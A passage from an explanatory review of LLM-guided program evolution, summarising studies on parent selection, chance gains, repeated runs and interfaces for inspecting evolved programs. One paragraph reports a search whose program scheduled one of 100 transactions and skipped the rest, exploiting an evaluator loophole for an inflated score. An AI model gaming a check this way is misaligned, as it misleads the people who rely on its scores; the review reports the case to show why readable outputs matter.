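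They also found that some gains were mostly luck. When the methods evolved procedures for answering mathematics questions, the search picked procedures that happened to do well the first time, and their scores fell after ten new evaluations. A written reason for such a gain would wrongly attribute a mostly chance result to the change in the procedure.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, found that the choice of parent matters a great deal. In 1,750 runs, they compared a search that always edits the best candidate so far with one that edits the original in every round. Both had the same limit of eight or 12 evaluations. The table gives the average accuracy on new examples for seven tasks. In the first five, the search evolves instructions for a language model, and in the last two it evolves Python functions.

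| Task | No feedback | Start over, see four failures | Start over, see a summary of all failures | Edit the best, see four failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming types of text | 28% | 41% | 68% | 92% |
| Converting dates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting customer requests | 0% | 50% | 63% | 93% |
| Writing support replies | 6% | 29% | 79% | 98% |
| Reasoning about negation | 90% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
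| Reading durations | 63% | 56% | 64% | 96% |
| Reading file sizes | 74% | 77% | 88% | 93% |

Editing the best candidate helped on the five tasks that required information the model could get only from feedback. On the other two, the model already had nearly all the information it needed. Using a stronger model to write the edits didn't reduce the advantage.

In a further task, a reader can check the cause by counting the category names in the instructions. The task was to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, which the instruction did not name at first. Yang and Shi told the model to copy any facts it learned into the instruction. The search that started over worked from the same four failures every time, named four categories and scored 32 percent. The search that edited its best candidate collected 11.7 category names on average and scored 86 percent.

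That sentence about copying facts had raised the second search's score from 37 percent. GEPA, which has a similar sentence in its standard prompt, scored 66 percent. So the original difference between the two systems came largely from a line in the prompt, and comparing their selection rules would not have explained it.

These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues, who used well-studied mathematical problems on which a model can often write a strong program at once. Their more successful method also reused earlier programs, although it ignored the scores. Yang and Shi chose several tasks where accumulating rules helps, and their search followed a single lineage. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives some support to evolution on the engineering problem of controlling a mobile network. With 64 proposals per run for each method, evolution kept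 improving, while repeated prompting gained little after its first few attempts.

Inheritance can also keep a search close to where it started. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. It concludes that this kind of evolution refines its starting program and does not discover very different ones on its own. So the reason for an evolved program's basic design may lie in the starting program, which a person usually chose.

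A single run is weak evidence for any of these explanations. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud services, EvoX ranked last of the three on a single run but first on the best of 40. On a scheduling task, one strategy stopped improving after 40 iterations, so more restarts were more useful than longer runs.

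That scheduling task also shows how useful a readable product can be. The score was

1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

and one strategy reached 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. Its program scheduled one of the 100 transactions and left out the other 99, which the evaluator failed to notice. Two of the 40 runs found this loophole. Anyone who had run the strategy once would have had a 5 percent chance of seeing it, and with ten runs the chance would have been 44 percent. The score looked like a breakthrough, but the program itself showed what had happened.

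### Experts who try to follow a run

Liang and colleagues interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students, who each explored a finished ShinkaEvolve run of 50 programs in the system's own web interface. Such a run is tiny for a genetic algorithm, but the participants felt overwhelmed. One said, "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand".

Participants wanted to know which strategies the search had tried and which were promising, but the interface mostly showed them code and scores. It mixed figures about the whole run with details of single programs, and it could compare a program only with its parent. The short descriptions of each edit were easy to miss. Two participants who found these descriptions called them the most helpful information.

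Liang and colleagues then built EvoMaestro, an interface that starts with an overview of the programs' family tree and lets users work down to single lines of code. A language model summarises the strategies and answers questions about the programs. Users can also suggest an edit, merge two programs or stop one from being used as a parent.

Twelve people tried both interfaces, with a different problem in each and 25 minutes per problem. They rated EvoMaestro significantly higher on all eight questions that applied to both. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for understanding was 6.20 for EvoMaestro and 4.65 for ShinkaEvolve's interface. The largest difference was in how well the interface supported the task, with a Cliff's delta of 0.694. This means that if each EvoMaestro rating is compared with each ShinkaEvolve rating, EvoMaestro's is higher in 100 more of the 144 pairs than it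 is lower. Median workload on a standard questionnaire was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with ShinkaEvolve's interface, a medium effect, and frustration improved the most. Participants' ratings of their effort and success did not differ between the interfaces.

These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood, and the study doesn't report whether their descriptions of the strategies were correct. Three of the 12 participants had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. EvoMaestro had a chat assistant and controls that the other interface lacked, so the ratings can't show how much the better overview contributed. By default, EvoMaestro groups programs by the model's stated reasoning, so wrong reasons would put programs in the wrong groups. Users can switch to grouping by code.

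In a longer trial, reading the summary of a run helped an expert improve the result, although the expert was one of the paper's authors. The expert spent seven days using EvoMaestro on a problem about routing traffic in a computing cluster. The generated summary mentioned how the best programs limited their searches, which made the expert wonder whether they were using all the time they had. Measured running times showed that the leading programs took at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. The expert told the model to make the programs search until just before the limit, and the best program's score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500.
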